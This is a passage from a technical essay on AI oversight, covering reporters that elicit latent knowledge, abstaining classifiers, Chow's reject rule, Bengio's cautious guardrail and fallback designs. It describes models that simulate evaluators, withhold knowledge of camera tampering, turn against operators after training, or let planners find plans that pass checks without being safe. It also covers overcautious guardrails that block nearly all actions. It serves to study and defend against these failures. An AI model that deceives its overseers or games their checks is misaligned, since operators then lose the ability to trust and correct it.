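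The safety requirement also allows no mistakes, but any real reporter would make some. A wrong YES would enter the next training set as a correct label, and later reporters would learn from it. Another reader imagined a system with 20 on-off actuators, which has about a million possible settings, half of them safe. If the process mislabels one setting in 1,024 and the errors are independent, the chance of labelling every safe setting correctly is about 10⁻²²³.

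Flint and colleagues suggested training several reporters and accepting a YES only when all of them agree. If two reporters each give a wrong YES to 1 per cent of harmful plans, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 0.01 per cent. But reporters trained on the same data may be wrong about the same plans, and then a hundred are no safer than one. A reader constructed an infinite family of predictors with this fault. Flint and colleagues proposed giving each reporter different sensors, such as a camera, a laser scanner or a microphone. That should help if a thief tampers with only one sensor. It would help much less if every reporter had learned to imitate human judgement and the plan fooled people whichever sensor they used.

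Several readers objected that repetition can't create evidence, because once a learner has drawn every conclusion the original labels support, a label it produces itself adds nothing. Flint and colleagues agreed, but replied that the rounds might be steps in one long calculation that gradually works out what the original labels imply. That is a fair reply, since theorems add nothing to the axioms either, and someone still has to derive them. It doesn't settle how much the original labels imply.

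One reader answered by constructing two possible worlds that have the same labels on the easy set but different answers for some case outside it. The reporter can't tell which world it is in, so a conservative one must not answer YES to that case in either. Flint and colleagues objected that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary machine learning, such as telling cats from dogs. But an ordinary classifier is allowed occasional mistakes, and its users usually test it on pictures similar to the ones it learned from. The reporter has to avoid every wrong YES on cases unlike its training cases. The two-worlds argument therefore threatens the guarantee more directly than the iteration does, and it doesn't assume repeated rounds.

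The iteration argument also depends on every case having a true answer. If the operators exclude plans that grind the diamond to dust, the final oracle never has to decide whether the dust is still the diamond, and much of the puzzle about values disappears. If they include such plans, it is much harder to believe they can always find another useful predictor. As the first section described, a planner can look for plans with clear outcomes, so the reporter can decline to answer about the strange ones. The mirrored dog is still a problem for this reply, because an owner who knew no chemistry would think the dog was clearly healthy. The owner could ask whether the dog will be able to eat, but would have to think of asking.

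### A later impossibility proof

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a different impossibility result. In their model, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. Suppose the evaluator is right about everything during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. A training method that does not favour any of the models that perform perfectly in training may then produce either an honest model or an *evaluation simulator* (the human simulator generalised to any evaluator), so it cannot guarantee honesty. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable model is an evaluation simulator.

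The proof shows that training can go wrong, but not how often it will. It also doesn't cover methods that favour honest models in other ways, such as feedback based on a model's internal computation. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable, so their model never declines. A model that gave a plan a 51 per cent chance of being safe would be honest to answer "safe", but operators should not run the plan based on that answer.

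If training can't distinguish the honest model from the simulator, a reporter that can decline has the option of answering only when the two agree.

### Answering only where the candidates agree

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, worked out how well this strategy can do. The learner starts with a set of candidate rules, *F*, and *m* labelled cases. It discards every rule that gets a label wrong. It answers a new case if all the remaining rules agree on it, and declines otherwise.

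This learner never gives a wrong answer if the labels contain no errors and the true rule is in *F*. Training can't eliminate the true rule, so it is always among the rules that must agree before the learner answers. No other strategy with the same guarantee can answer more often. If a learner answered "safe" when one remaining rule gives "unsafe", that rule might be the true one, which would make the answer wrong.

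The guarantee doesn't depend on new cases resembling old ones, but the coverage does. If new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases and *F* is finite, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*

coverage ≥ 1 − (|*F*| ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / *m*

where |*F*| is the number of candidate rules. With 100 rules, 1,000 labelled cases and *δ* = 0.05, the learner answers at least 92.8 per cent of new cases. An ordinary learner that picks any remaining rule and always answers would, by the standard bound, be wrong on at most 0.8 per cent. The cautious learner may therefore decline on up to 7.2 per cent of cases to avoid errors on 0.8 per cent.

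The number of labels needed to guarantee coverage grows quickly with the number of rules, because the coverage bound depends on the number itself, while the ordinary error bound depends only on its logarithm. With 10,000 rules, the coverage bound guarantees no coverage until the learner has nearly 7,000 labels. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, in general, no bound can be much better.

With infinitely many rules, coverage can fall to zero. Suppose each rule is a straight line dividing safe cases from unsafe ones, and the cases lie on two curved arcs that bulge towards each other. The rules agree only inside the polygon whose corners are the labelled points on each arc. Each arc touches its polygon only at those points, so the learner declines on every new case, however many labels it has.

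Results are better when the data are less awkward. For straight-line rules and cases drawn from a fixed number of bell-shaped clusters, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the declined share shrinks roughly as (log *m*)^(*d*²) / *m*, where *m* is the number of labels and *d* is the number of features. But with ten features the exponent is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing for any realistic number of labels.

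To avoid listing the rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener suggest adding the new case to the training set with the label "safe" and checking whether any rule fits all the data, then doing the same with "unsafe". The learner declines if it finds a fitting rule for each label. A large neural network can usually fit either label, so if the candidate rules include all such networks, the reporter would decline on almost everything outside its training set. The designer has to restrict the candidates, for example to simple functions of the predictor's record, and the guarantee then depends on the true rule being among them.

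In the SmartVault, the candidates would include the direct translator and the human simulator. The reporter would approve a plan only if the diamond was safe and a person watching the video would also believe it was. It would decline to answer about the screen plan because the two candidates disagree. ARC's proposal to train many reporters and act on a single alarm is a rough version of this strategy. It checks a small group of reporters rather than every one that fits the labels, so it is certain to catch a theft only if the group contains a direct translator.

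*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) extends the idea to problems where no candidate rule is perfect. The learner declines to answer in a region that shrinks as it gets more data, and it can match the best available rule wherever it does answer. But if the best available reporter approves some thefts, a reporter trained this way may approve them too.

### A threshold example

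Suppose each plan has a complexity *x* between 0 and 1, and is safe if *x* is at most some unknown threshold *t*. The reporter's candidates are all the possible thresholds.

People first label 100 plans drawn at random from the whole range. If *t* is 0.7, the most complex plan labelled safe might be at 0.69 and the simplest one labelled unsafe at 0.71. Every threshold that fits the labels lies between these two plans, so the reporter answers yes up to 0.69 and no from 0.71, and declines in between. On average, *n* random labels leave a gap of about 2/(*n* + 1) of the range, which is 2 per cent here. In about 96 per cent of such samples, the gap is smaller than 5 per cent.

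Now suppose people can judge only plans up to 0.5, and all 100 labelled plans are safe. Any threshold from 0.5 to 1 fits the labels. For a plan at 0.6, a threshold of 0.55 gives "unsafe" and one of 0.8 gives "safe", so the reporter has to decline, as it does for every plan above 0.5.

| What the operators have | Thresholds that still fit | Where the reporter declines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labels from the whole range, with *t* = 0.7 | About 0.69 to 0.71 | About 2% of the range |
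| 100 labels from 0 to 0.5, all safe | 0.5 to 1 | Everything above 0.5 |
| A million labels from 0 to 0.5, all safe | 0.5 to 1 | Everything above 0.5 |
| The same million, plus one safe label at 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 | Everything above 0.8 |

For oversight, the relevant case is the one where people can label only plans below 0.5, because operators want a reporter for the plans they can't label. A planner that searches for high-scoring plans may propose mostly complex ones. If all its plans lie above 0.5, the reporter declines every time, and the operators get no useful work from the planner.

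The example also shows how the iteration would go wrong. Suppose *t* is 0.7 and each new reporter extends the approved range by 10%, to 0.55, 0.605, 0.666 and then 0.732. The fourth reporter makes the first false approvals, which enter the next training set as correct labels. By the eighth round, the reporters approve everything. The operators could not have detected the problem from the easy set's labels, because those labels would be the same if *t* were 1.

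### When new cases may be anything

The agreement strategy keeps its safety guarantee on unfamiliar cases, but gives no control over how often it declines. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives guarantees for a learner that is allowed a small error rate and can see the new cases in advance. The learner receives *n* labelled cases from a distribution *P* and *n* unlabelled new cases from any distribution *Q*, including one chosen to mislead it. The labels are still assumed to be error-free, and the true rule to belong to a known class.

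The learner first trains a rule *h*. It then looks for another rule that agrees with *h* on the labelled cases but disagrees on many of the new ones, and declines wherever the two disagree. It repeats the search until no remaining rule disagrees with *h* on more than a small share of the new cases. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, it gives wrong answers on at most 2*ε* of the cases from *Q* and declines on at most *ε* of those from *P*, where

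*ε* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/*δ*) / *n*

Here *d* is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. It equals 1 for thresholds. With a million cases of each kind and *δ* = 0.05, *ε* is about 0.011, so the learner would be wrong on at most 2.2 per cent of new cases and decline on at most 1.1 per cent of familiar ones. With 100 cases of each kind, *ε* is greater than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

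An error rate of 2.2 per cent doesn't meet Flint and colleagues' safety requirement, and the limit on how often the learner declines applies only to familiar cases, drawn from *P*. On new cases, drawn from *Q*, the share it declines is at most the share it declines on *P* plus the *total variation distance* between *P* and *Q*, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the labels cover plans from 0 to 0.5 and new plans are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the distance is 0.5, so the learner may decline on about half of the new plans. If the planner proposes only plans above 0.5, the distance is 1 and the learner may decline on all of them.

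The learner needs to see the new cases in advance because an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwritten letters by finding one misclassified image of each of eight letters and filling half the test set with thousands of nearly identical copies. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides when to decline without looking at the test set as a whole, had an error rate of 77 per cent on this test, compared with 0.8 per cent on a test that mixed in ordinary capital letters. A simplified version of the new method kept both errors and refusals low, because a dense cluster of unfamiliar images stands out in a batch. A vault's operators could easily supply such a batch, since a planner can list thousands of candidate plans before anyone runs one.

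The guarantees weaken further when no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule is wrong on 1 per cent of both familiar and new cases, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee to keep both errors on new cases and refusals on familiar ones below about 3.5 per cent. A method in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) has an error bound inversely proportional to the permitted refusal rate on familiar cases, so halving that rate doubles the bound on wrong answers.

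Computation is another obstacle, because rejecting a whole batch of plans as too unfamiliar may be no easier than judging each one. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that without assumptions about the training distribution, a fast method for rejecting batches would also yield a fast method for rejecting individual cases. Even for straight-line rules, either method would solve a learning problem that has long lacked an efficient solution. The paper also gives a fast method for such rules that works if the learner can request labels for cases of its choice, but those cases must come from the range that the training distribution covers. In the threshold example, such requests would not help with plans above 0.5.

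### What would carry an answer beyond the easy set

*Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on learning to imitate an expert, concludes that, in general, a guarantee covering every possible change in the cases requires either assuming some structure or allowing the learner not to act. A reporter that has to approve unfamiliar plans therefore needs an assumption that its labels don't provide.

In the threshold example, the operators could use outside knowledge of *t*. If engineers can show that every plan up to 0.8 is safe, the reporter can approve those plans. But all the extra coverage then comes from the engineers' argument, and none from the reporter's million labels.

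One hard-to-obtain label can achieve the same result. If a team works for a month to establish that a plan at 0.8 is safe, the reporter can approve every simpler plan. This works only if a single threshold separates safe plans from harmful ones. If some plans at 0.6 are harmful for an unrelated reason, the true rule was never among the candidates, and the reporter will approve those plans with full confidence.

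A more promising assumption is that the easy set covers whatever determines safety. Suppose a plan endangers the diamond only by shaking the pedestal too hard, and one-actuator plans include both gentle and violent shaking. People's labels would then show how much shaking is safe, and the reporter could apply that limit to a plan with forty thousand steps. The operators would have to assume that a plan's length doesn't itself affect safety, which they can't check using short plans alone.

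Research on training models from incomplete labels uses a related condition. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) studies *coverage expansion*, in which a model does well on cases that its labelling source left unlabelled. This mainly requires cases with wrong or missing labels to have many neighbours with correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this result and attributes much of the improvement to overlap cases. These cases contain both a pattern the weaker labeller can use and a harder pattern, which the stronger model can learn from them.

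For the vault, an overlap case might be a complicated plan that people can still label because it happens to leave the diamond in plain view of a visitor. The reporter could learn from such cases what a safe complicated plan looks like inside the predictor. The threshold example has no such cases, since a plan at 0.9 has no labelled neighbours. Even where the condition holds, the theory limits only the average error rate. Operators could use that limit to set an acceptable level of risk, but a planner might still find the plans on which the reporter is wrong.

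## When should a missing answer stop a plan, and what should happen instead?

The highest probability of harm the operators should accept from a plan depends on what the plan is worth, how bad the harm would be, and what they could do instead. This limit is easy to work out but hard to apply when the reporter declines to answer, because nobody knows whether the plan's probability of harm is above or below it.

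### A limit on the probability of harm

Suppose a plan gains *V* if it is harmless and loses *L* if it is harmful, and the fallback is worth *F*. If the probability of harm is *p*, running the plan is worth on average

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*

The operators should run the plan only if this comes to more than *F*, which means

*p* < (*V* − *F*) / (*V* + *L*)

The top of the fraction is what the operators give up by holding a harmless plan. The bottom is the gap between a plan that goes well and one that goes badly. With *V* = 10 and *L* = 1000, the limit depends on the fallback:

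| Situation | *F* | Highest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|---|
| The building is empty and the vault can stand idle | 0 | 0.99% |
| A simpler plan would do part of the job | 6 | 0.40% |
| A thief is inside, and doing nothing carries a 2% risk of losing the diamond | −20 | 2.97% |

A better fallback makes the rule stricter, because the operators lose less by turning the plan down. When the fallback is bad, a riskier plan can be worth accepting. With the thief inside, doing nothing is worth −20, while a plan with a 2.5 per cent chance of harm is worth −15.25 on average.

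The limit also falls as the potential harm grows. If the harm would cost 100,000 instead of 1,000, the limit for an idle vault falls to about 0.01 per cent. If the harm would permanently end the vault's work, *L* has to include everything the vault would have earned afterwards.

### Chow's reject option

This rule is much older than AI oversight. In the 1950s, machines that read printed characters had to cope with worn type and electrical noise. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) applied decision theory to the problem by assigning a loss to each outcome in advance and designing the system to minimize expected loss. It also considered minimizing the error rate for a given share of rejected characters. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rejection rule and a general relation between errors and rejections.

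The usual modern version assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, *c* to a refusal and 0 to a right answer. The system should answer only if its most probable label has a probability above 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, it answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" when that probability is below 0.2, and otherwise declines.

The same rule applies to the vault, with different losses. Compared with running a harmless plan, falling back loses *V* − *F* and running a harmful plan loses *V* + *L*. The operators run the plan if the probability that it is harmless exceeds 1 − *c*, where *c* = (*V* − *F*)/(*V* + *L*). The vault needs only one threshold because the operators fall back after either a "no" or a missing answer.

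*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability is on. The reporter therefore doesn't have to supply an exact probability, and a trusted yes can mean "the probability of harm is below the limit".

But the limit can change from one night to the next. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the rejection cost in the rule vary from case to case, as *F* does when a thief walks in. *Removable Defects* (2026) applies Chow's rule to AI systems that can either act or escalate, and concludes that a system is badly built if nobody can change its threshold when the stakes rise. If a reporter always says "yes" at 99 per cent confidence, its threshold would be too low whenever the simpler plan is available, because the operators should then demand 99.6 per cent.

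Chow's rule is the best possible only if the probabilities are right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says they are impossible to know exactly in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimates contain errors. *Removable Defects* cites earlier work showing that if the acting model can learn only a restricted set of rules, the best rejection rule is not a threshold on that model's own confidence. The detector then has to be a separate function, which favours a reporter that does more than repeat the planner's confidence.

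### When nobody knows the probability

Some missing answers come with a usable probability that the plan will fail. In the earlier example of the thief's closed bag, the predictor put this at 40 per cent, far above any of the limits in the table. The operators should hold the plan, and they need only Chow's rule to decide this.

The ceiling plan is different because nobody has tested the reporter on a diamond that moves, so any number it gives may be meaningless. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates the two situations. *Ambiguity rejection* covers regions where the model can't recover the right answer, sometimes no matter how much data it has, and *novelty rejection* covers cases unlike the training data. Novelty is the harder problem for the operators, who can interpret a missing answer in two ways.

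**The expected-value reading** uses the harm rate among past unanswered plans as *p*. If people examined 1,000 of these plans and found that 5 would have been harmful, the operators take *p* to be 0.5 per cent. They run the next unanswered plan if the vault would otherwise stand idle, but hold it if the simpler plan is available.

*CORA* (2026) uses averages of this kind for AI agents that operate mobile phones. A second model, the Guardian, gives each proposed action a risk score, and the phone carries out the action only if the score is at or below a threshold. The designers set the threshold based on the expected harm from the actions the agent carries out. The Guardian scores each action using the screen, the user's goal and recent history, whereas a reporter would read the predictor's computation.

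Averages like this can hide how often the executed actions are harmful. *CORA* counts harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions, including those the phone rejected. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions, carries out 20 and does harm with 10 of them, the rate is 1 per cent, even though half the actions it carried out were harmful.

The same thing happens in *conformal prediction*, a method that returns a set of labels and guarantees that the set will miss the true label in only a chosen share *ε* of cases. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, turn it into a system that can decline by accepting only sets with one label. In a yes-or-no problem, a set with both labels can't be wrong and an empty set always is. So the error rate among accepted answers is

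(*ε* − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets

If *ε* is 1 per cent, no sets are empty, and 10 per cent of sets contain a single label, the system is wrong on 10 per cent of the answers it gives. The guarantee also assumes that old and new cases were equally likely to come in any order, and a planner that changes what it proposes breaks that assumption.

People never see what a held plan would have done, so they would need another way to estimate the harm rate. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) models the same problem with an agent that can act or abstain, and that learns nothing about what acting would have brought when it abstains. People would have to work out the consequences of held plans by other means. To be 95 per cent confident that the harm rate is below 0.99 per cent, they would have to examine about 300 unanswered plans and find no harmful ones. For a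 limit of 0.4 per cent they would need about 750, and for 0.01 per cent about 30,000.

Even a well-measured rate combines no-answers that had different causes. If most past no-answers came from vague questions about harmless plans, the rate is weak evidence about a reporter that has begun to withhold what it knows about camera tampering.

**The worst-case reading** is to treat every unanswered plan as harmful and refuse it. This doesn't require knowing the harm rate, and a missing answer can never lead to approval of a harmful plan. Each refusal of a harmless plan loses *V* − *F*.

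A milder version assumes the worst only within the range that the evidence allows. *SAGE* (2026), a design for filtering what a generative model is asked and what it replies, starts from a set Π of probability estimates that all fit the evidence. Each estimate π spreads its probability over five conditions *z*, from harmless to imminent severe harm. The risk of a response *g* is then its worst expected loss:

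*K*(*g*) = max over π in Π of Σ π(*z*) *C*(*g*, *z*)

where *C*(*g*, *z*) is the loss from response *g* in condition *z*. *SAGE* works on requests and replies, so it has no predictor of a plan's effects to question.

Suppose the evidence leaves *p* at either 0.5 per cent or 5 per cent, with an idle vault as the fallback. Running the plan is worth 4.95 at the lower figure and −40.5 at the higher one. Under the worst-case reading, the operators hold the plan. Under the expected-value reading, they run it only if they think the higher figure has less than about an 11 per cent chance of being right. Because the possible loss is so large, a modest doubt is enough for them to hold the plan under both readings.

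Operators who apply the worst-case reading to the plan but assume nothing bad about the fallback will always fall back, even when that is more dangerous. *SAGE*'s formula avoids this because it scores every response, including refusal. With a thief in the building, the operators would also have to ask how badly standing still could go.

### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed a guardrail between the two readings. They imagine a committee whose members each hold a theory that fits the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of harm fails if the right member is in a small minority. Taking the highest estimate can't understate the risk, but one far-fetched theory could then stop everything.

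The guardrail takes the highest estimate among theories that are plausible enough:

1. Give each theory a prior weight, and update the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in.
2. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
3. Keep a theory if its weight is at least *α* times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it.
4. Find the highest probability of harm that any kept theory gives the proposed action, and reject the action if this exceeds a limit *C*.

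Suppose the vault's operators have four theories about the thief:

| Theory | Current weight | Probability that the plan does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with no tools | 60% | 0.1% |
| Alone, with a drill | 30% | 0.5% |
| Has an accomplice | 8% | 4% |
| Has already altered a camera | 2% | 10% |

The weighted average is 0.73 per cent, so operators who rely on it would run the plan under a limit of 0.99 per cent. With *α* = 0.05, the guardrail keeps the first three theories, produces a figure of 4 per cent and rejects the plan. With *α* = 0.2, it keeps only the first two, produces a figure of 0.5 per cent and lets the plan run. With *α* = 0.01, it keeps all four, produces a figure of 10 per cent and rejects the plan.

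Bengio and colleagues prove that if *α* is less than *δ* times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the guardrail never understates the true risk of any action. The proof works because evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. The chance that the theory's weight ever falls below *δ* times its prior is at most *δ*. As long as the weight stays above that level, it also stays above *α*, so the guardrail still includes the true theory.

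If the four theories started with equal weights and the operators wanted 95 per cent confidence, *α* would have to be below 0.0125, so they would have to keep the altered camera on the list. With a thousand equally weighted theories, *α* would have to be below 0.00005, so operators who start with more theories have to keep less likely ones.

The guarantee holds even if the kind of data changes over time, but only if the true theory is on the list from the start and the weights are exact. The agreement strategy in the previous section had a similar condition. This guardrail is close to a probabilistic version of that strategy, since it allows an action only if the risk is below the limit under every plausible theory. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. There, the operators can eventually rely on the single theory with the highest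 product of weight and harm probability, but they can't tell from the theorem how much data is enough.

The guardrail can also help when the data don't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Suppose two theories differ only in whether "harm" means that the diamond is gone or that the records show it as gone. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of evidence favours the right one. But with a small enough *α*, the guardrail will very probably keep both. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the screen plan the first time the planner proposes it.

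This protection lasts only until the records first fail. After an unnoticed theft, the data would fit the theory about records better than the right theory, perhaps much better, and the right theory could drop off the list.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a small simulated game. An agent chooses among ten actions, each with a visible row of ten random zeros and ones. There is also one hidden row of ten zeros and ones. An action's average reward is the number of places where its row and the hidden row both have a one. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden rows is a theory, and all are equally likely at the start. The agent learns about the hidden row from the rewards it receives, which include random noise.

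If a reward goes above a certain level, the "bandit" explodes and the episode ends. That level is roughly the expected reward of the best action, so the actions with the highest expected reward are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten actions. The researchers compared guardrails over 10,000 episodes.

At the most cautious settings, with *α* close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action. Few episodes ended in an explosion, but the agent earned little. Raising the limit *C* didn't help much, because the guardrail tended to overestimate the risk. With *α* close to 1, the guardrail seldom rejected anything and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more, but at *C* = 0.1 so many episodes ended early that its earnings began to fall.

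Middle settings gave no clear advantage over a guardrail that averaged the theories. Sometimes the agent earned less and exploded more often than with averaging, and sometimes the reverse. A guardrail given the hidden row allowed almost no explosions when *C* was small. But at *C* = 0.1 it also allowed many, since 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk lead to an explosion about 93 per cent of the time.

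With 1,024 theories, the theorem gives a 95 per cent guarantee only if *α* is below about 0.00005, and no guarantee if *α* is above about 0.001. In a separate run without rejections, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theorem requires. But when an action's true risk was 50 per cent, the guardrail usually underestimated it at large values of *α*. Those settings did well overall because of the less dangerous actions, where mistakes matter less.

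The most cautious settings were safe largely because they stopped the agent from playing. The best fallback available in the game is to end the episode, and rejecting an action also prevents an observation that might have shown the action was safe. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

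Liaw and Plaut show how an agent might learn to drop some of this caution. Their agent sees a case and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a standing policy, for a reward of at most 1 that can be hugely negative. They assume the reward changes only gradually as cases become less familiar. The agent commits only inside a trusted region around the familiar cases, and only where the evidence doesn't already show that committing is harmful. It accepts small losses to learn.

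If the cases come from a fixed distribution, the agent's average shortfall per round compared with perfect choices shrinks to zero, though the bound on that shortfall grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a case. If every case is far from the familiar ones, no method can guarantee this, and the best the agent can do is abstain every time. The vault would be in this position if the planner proposed only plans like the one with forty thousand steps.

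### LawZero's later guardrail

Bengio has continued this work at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would predict without having goals, as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would reject an action whose probability of harm exceeded a limit. It would also reject questions with a nearly impossible premise, because a probability that depends on an impossible event is undefined. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero is first aiming to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

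In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the guardrail an exact rule. For each answer, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm, *p*, with the answer released and with it withheld. If releasing the answer raises the *log-odds* of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by at least a set amount, the system returns "noprediction", which can trigger a fallback.

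The comparison with withholding improves on a fixed limit because silence has consequences too. But it doesn't give the same decisions as the expected-value rule. An answer that raises the risk from 2 to 3 per cent adds about 0.4 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 0.01 to 1 per cent adds about 4.6. With a possible loss of 1,000, the expected extra damage is about 10 in both cases. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 for the increase in log-odds would release the first answer and withhold the second.

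The rule also uses the predictor's single probability, which averages over theories, instead of the highest probability from any plausible theory. Bengio and colleagues rely on a conservative threshold to allow for errors in the averaged probability.

The main theorem in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concerns the danger that training might produce a predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way across many answers. It bounds the probability of this by the product of two quantities that nobody can compute directly in practice. The paper acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes, which are what operators have to fear in an unfamiliar case, where the predictor may give a low risk and be wrong. The paper also describes eliciting latent knowledge as only partly solved, since a model might hold beliefs that it can't express in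 statements.

Bengio and colleagues restrict their rule to settings where withholding an answer is the conservative choice. They write that where abstaining carries its own risk, the threshold needs separate analysis, and a system that takes actions needs a conservative default.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

Stopping a plan partway can cause harm even when the model isn't hostile. The Alignment Research Center warned that even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, but its warning concerned a model that behaves well in training and then turns against its operators. Suppose the long plan has lifted the diamond out of its case when the reporter is asked about the next step and returns "I don't know". If the actuators freeze, the diamond hangs in the open. If the same system also runs the building's fire doors, pausing its plans leaves people without a service they depend on. Even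 when a plan is safe to finish, the operators therefore need to ask before it starts where it can safely be stopped.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, tested this problem in simulated driving. In one of their examples, a car moving at 10 metres a second is 26 metres from an obstacle, so it has 2.6 seconds to avoid a collision. If a guardrail refuses to let the AI steer, the car will crash.

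ReGuard is a small language model trained to judge whether a proposed action would still leave a way to avoid a collision, and to take over the steering if it would not. It was used to protect three language models that were driving, each at least as large as ReGuard. For comparison, a version of LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, was trained that could only stop the simulation when it detected danger.

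ReGuard gave the highest share of safe arrivals with all three drivers. The stop-only guardrail had the fewest crashes, but only because the simulation ended before the car hit anything, whereas a real car would still be on the road after switching off. This guardrail produced no more safe arrivals than the drivers did alone.

Adding a recovery driver to the stop-only guardrail helped little, even though one of these drivers reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs when it steered the whole way, compared with 77.3 per cent for ReGuard. The stop-only detector had learned to predict only whether the *next* action would cause a crash, so its warnings often came too late for the recovery driver to steer away. The detector has to account for what the fallback can do and hand over while the fallback can still work.

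Unlike a reporter, ReGuard does not answer questions in words, and it learned from simulated crashes, which few real tasks can supply. It also overestimated its ability to recover, identifying only 56 per cent of the actions after which its recovery would fail.

Inaction can also do harm in a shopping task. Pandya and colleagues gave an agent a basket worth $469.89, a budget of $50 and a fixed number of steps before checkout. An agent that left the basket unchanged would have overspent by about $420. ReGuard and GPT-4o each got the total under budget for seven of eight starting baskets. The unguarded eight-billion-parameter Llama model did so for five.

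### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The situation will keep | Harm is already under way, or people depend on the system |
| Use a simpler plan | People can judge it themselves | Only complicated plans do the job |
| Gather information and ask again | Someone can find out the missing fact in time | Time is short, or the reporter is withholding the answer |
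| Hand over to a person | The person knows something safe to do | The person has no safe option, or too little time |

**A simpler plan** is the most natural choice when the vault has one. Dropping the steel door may protect the diamond less well than the long plan would, but people can see what it does. Operators can also ask the planner for a revision. In *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail for agents that use computers blocks actions that are unsafe or unrelated to the task and returns a short explanation, and the agent then proposes a new action from the same state. The guardrail is a prompted model that looks at the screen, the instruction and the action, and it has no access to a predictor as a reporter does. Revision works there because the screen usually stays the same while the agent tries again, but a thief won't wait for a new plan. A planner that gets repeated chances may also find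 a plan that passes the check without being safe, which a later section discusses.

**Gathering information** can be worth a good deal. Suppose an unanswered plan has a 2 per cent chance of harm and the fallback is to leave the vault idle. Running the plan is worth −10.2 on average and holding it is worth 0, so the operators should hold it. Now suppose they can send a guard to look in the thief's bag, which lowers the value of any outcome by 1 and always shows whether the plan is harmful. Looking first and then deciding is worth 8.8 on average. If the guard misses one harmful plan in ten, it is still worth 6.8. If the guard misses half of them, a clear report leaves the risk at 1.01 per cent, just over the limit, so the operators hold the plan anyway and lose 1 by looking.

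*Removable Defects* gives a reason for optimism, since detecting that a task is out of bounds can be much easier than solving it. Three independent checks that each miss one harmful plan in ten would together miss only one in a thousand, though three that all rely on the same hacked camera would be no better than one.

Gathering more information helps only when the reporter declined because it didn't have enough, not when the question was vague or the reporter is withholding the answer. Checking may also be risky, for example if a guard has to go near a thief to do it.

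**Handing over to a person** requires only that the person know *some* safe action in the present situation. They don't have to understand the forty thousand steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) analyse this arrangement in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never sees how close it came to disaster, so it can learn only from the mentor. Its performance is measured by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, and the goal is to do nearly as well as the mentor would.

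In the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But suppose that an action the mentor takes in one case is almost as safe in similar cases, and that the mentor's way of choosing belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the standard setting, where there are no catastrophes. Then both the rate of questions and the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor can go to zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same idea to worlds that the agent's actions can permanently change. The agent acts when the situation is familiar and otherwise asks.

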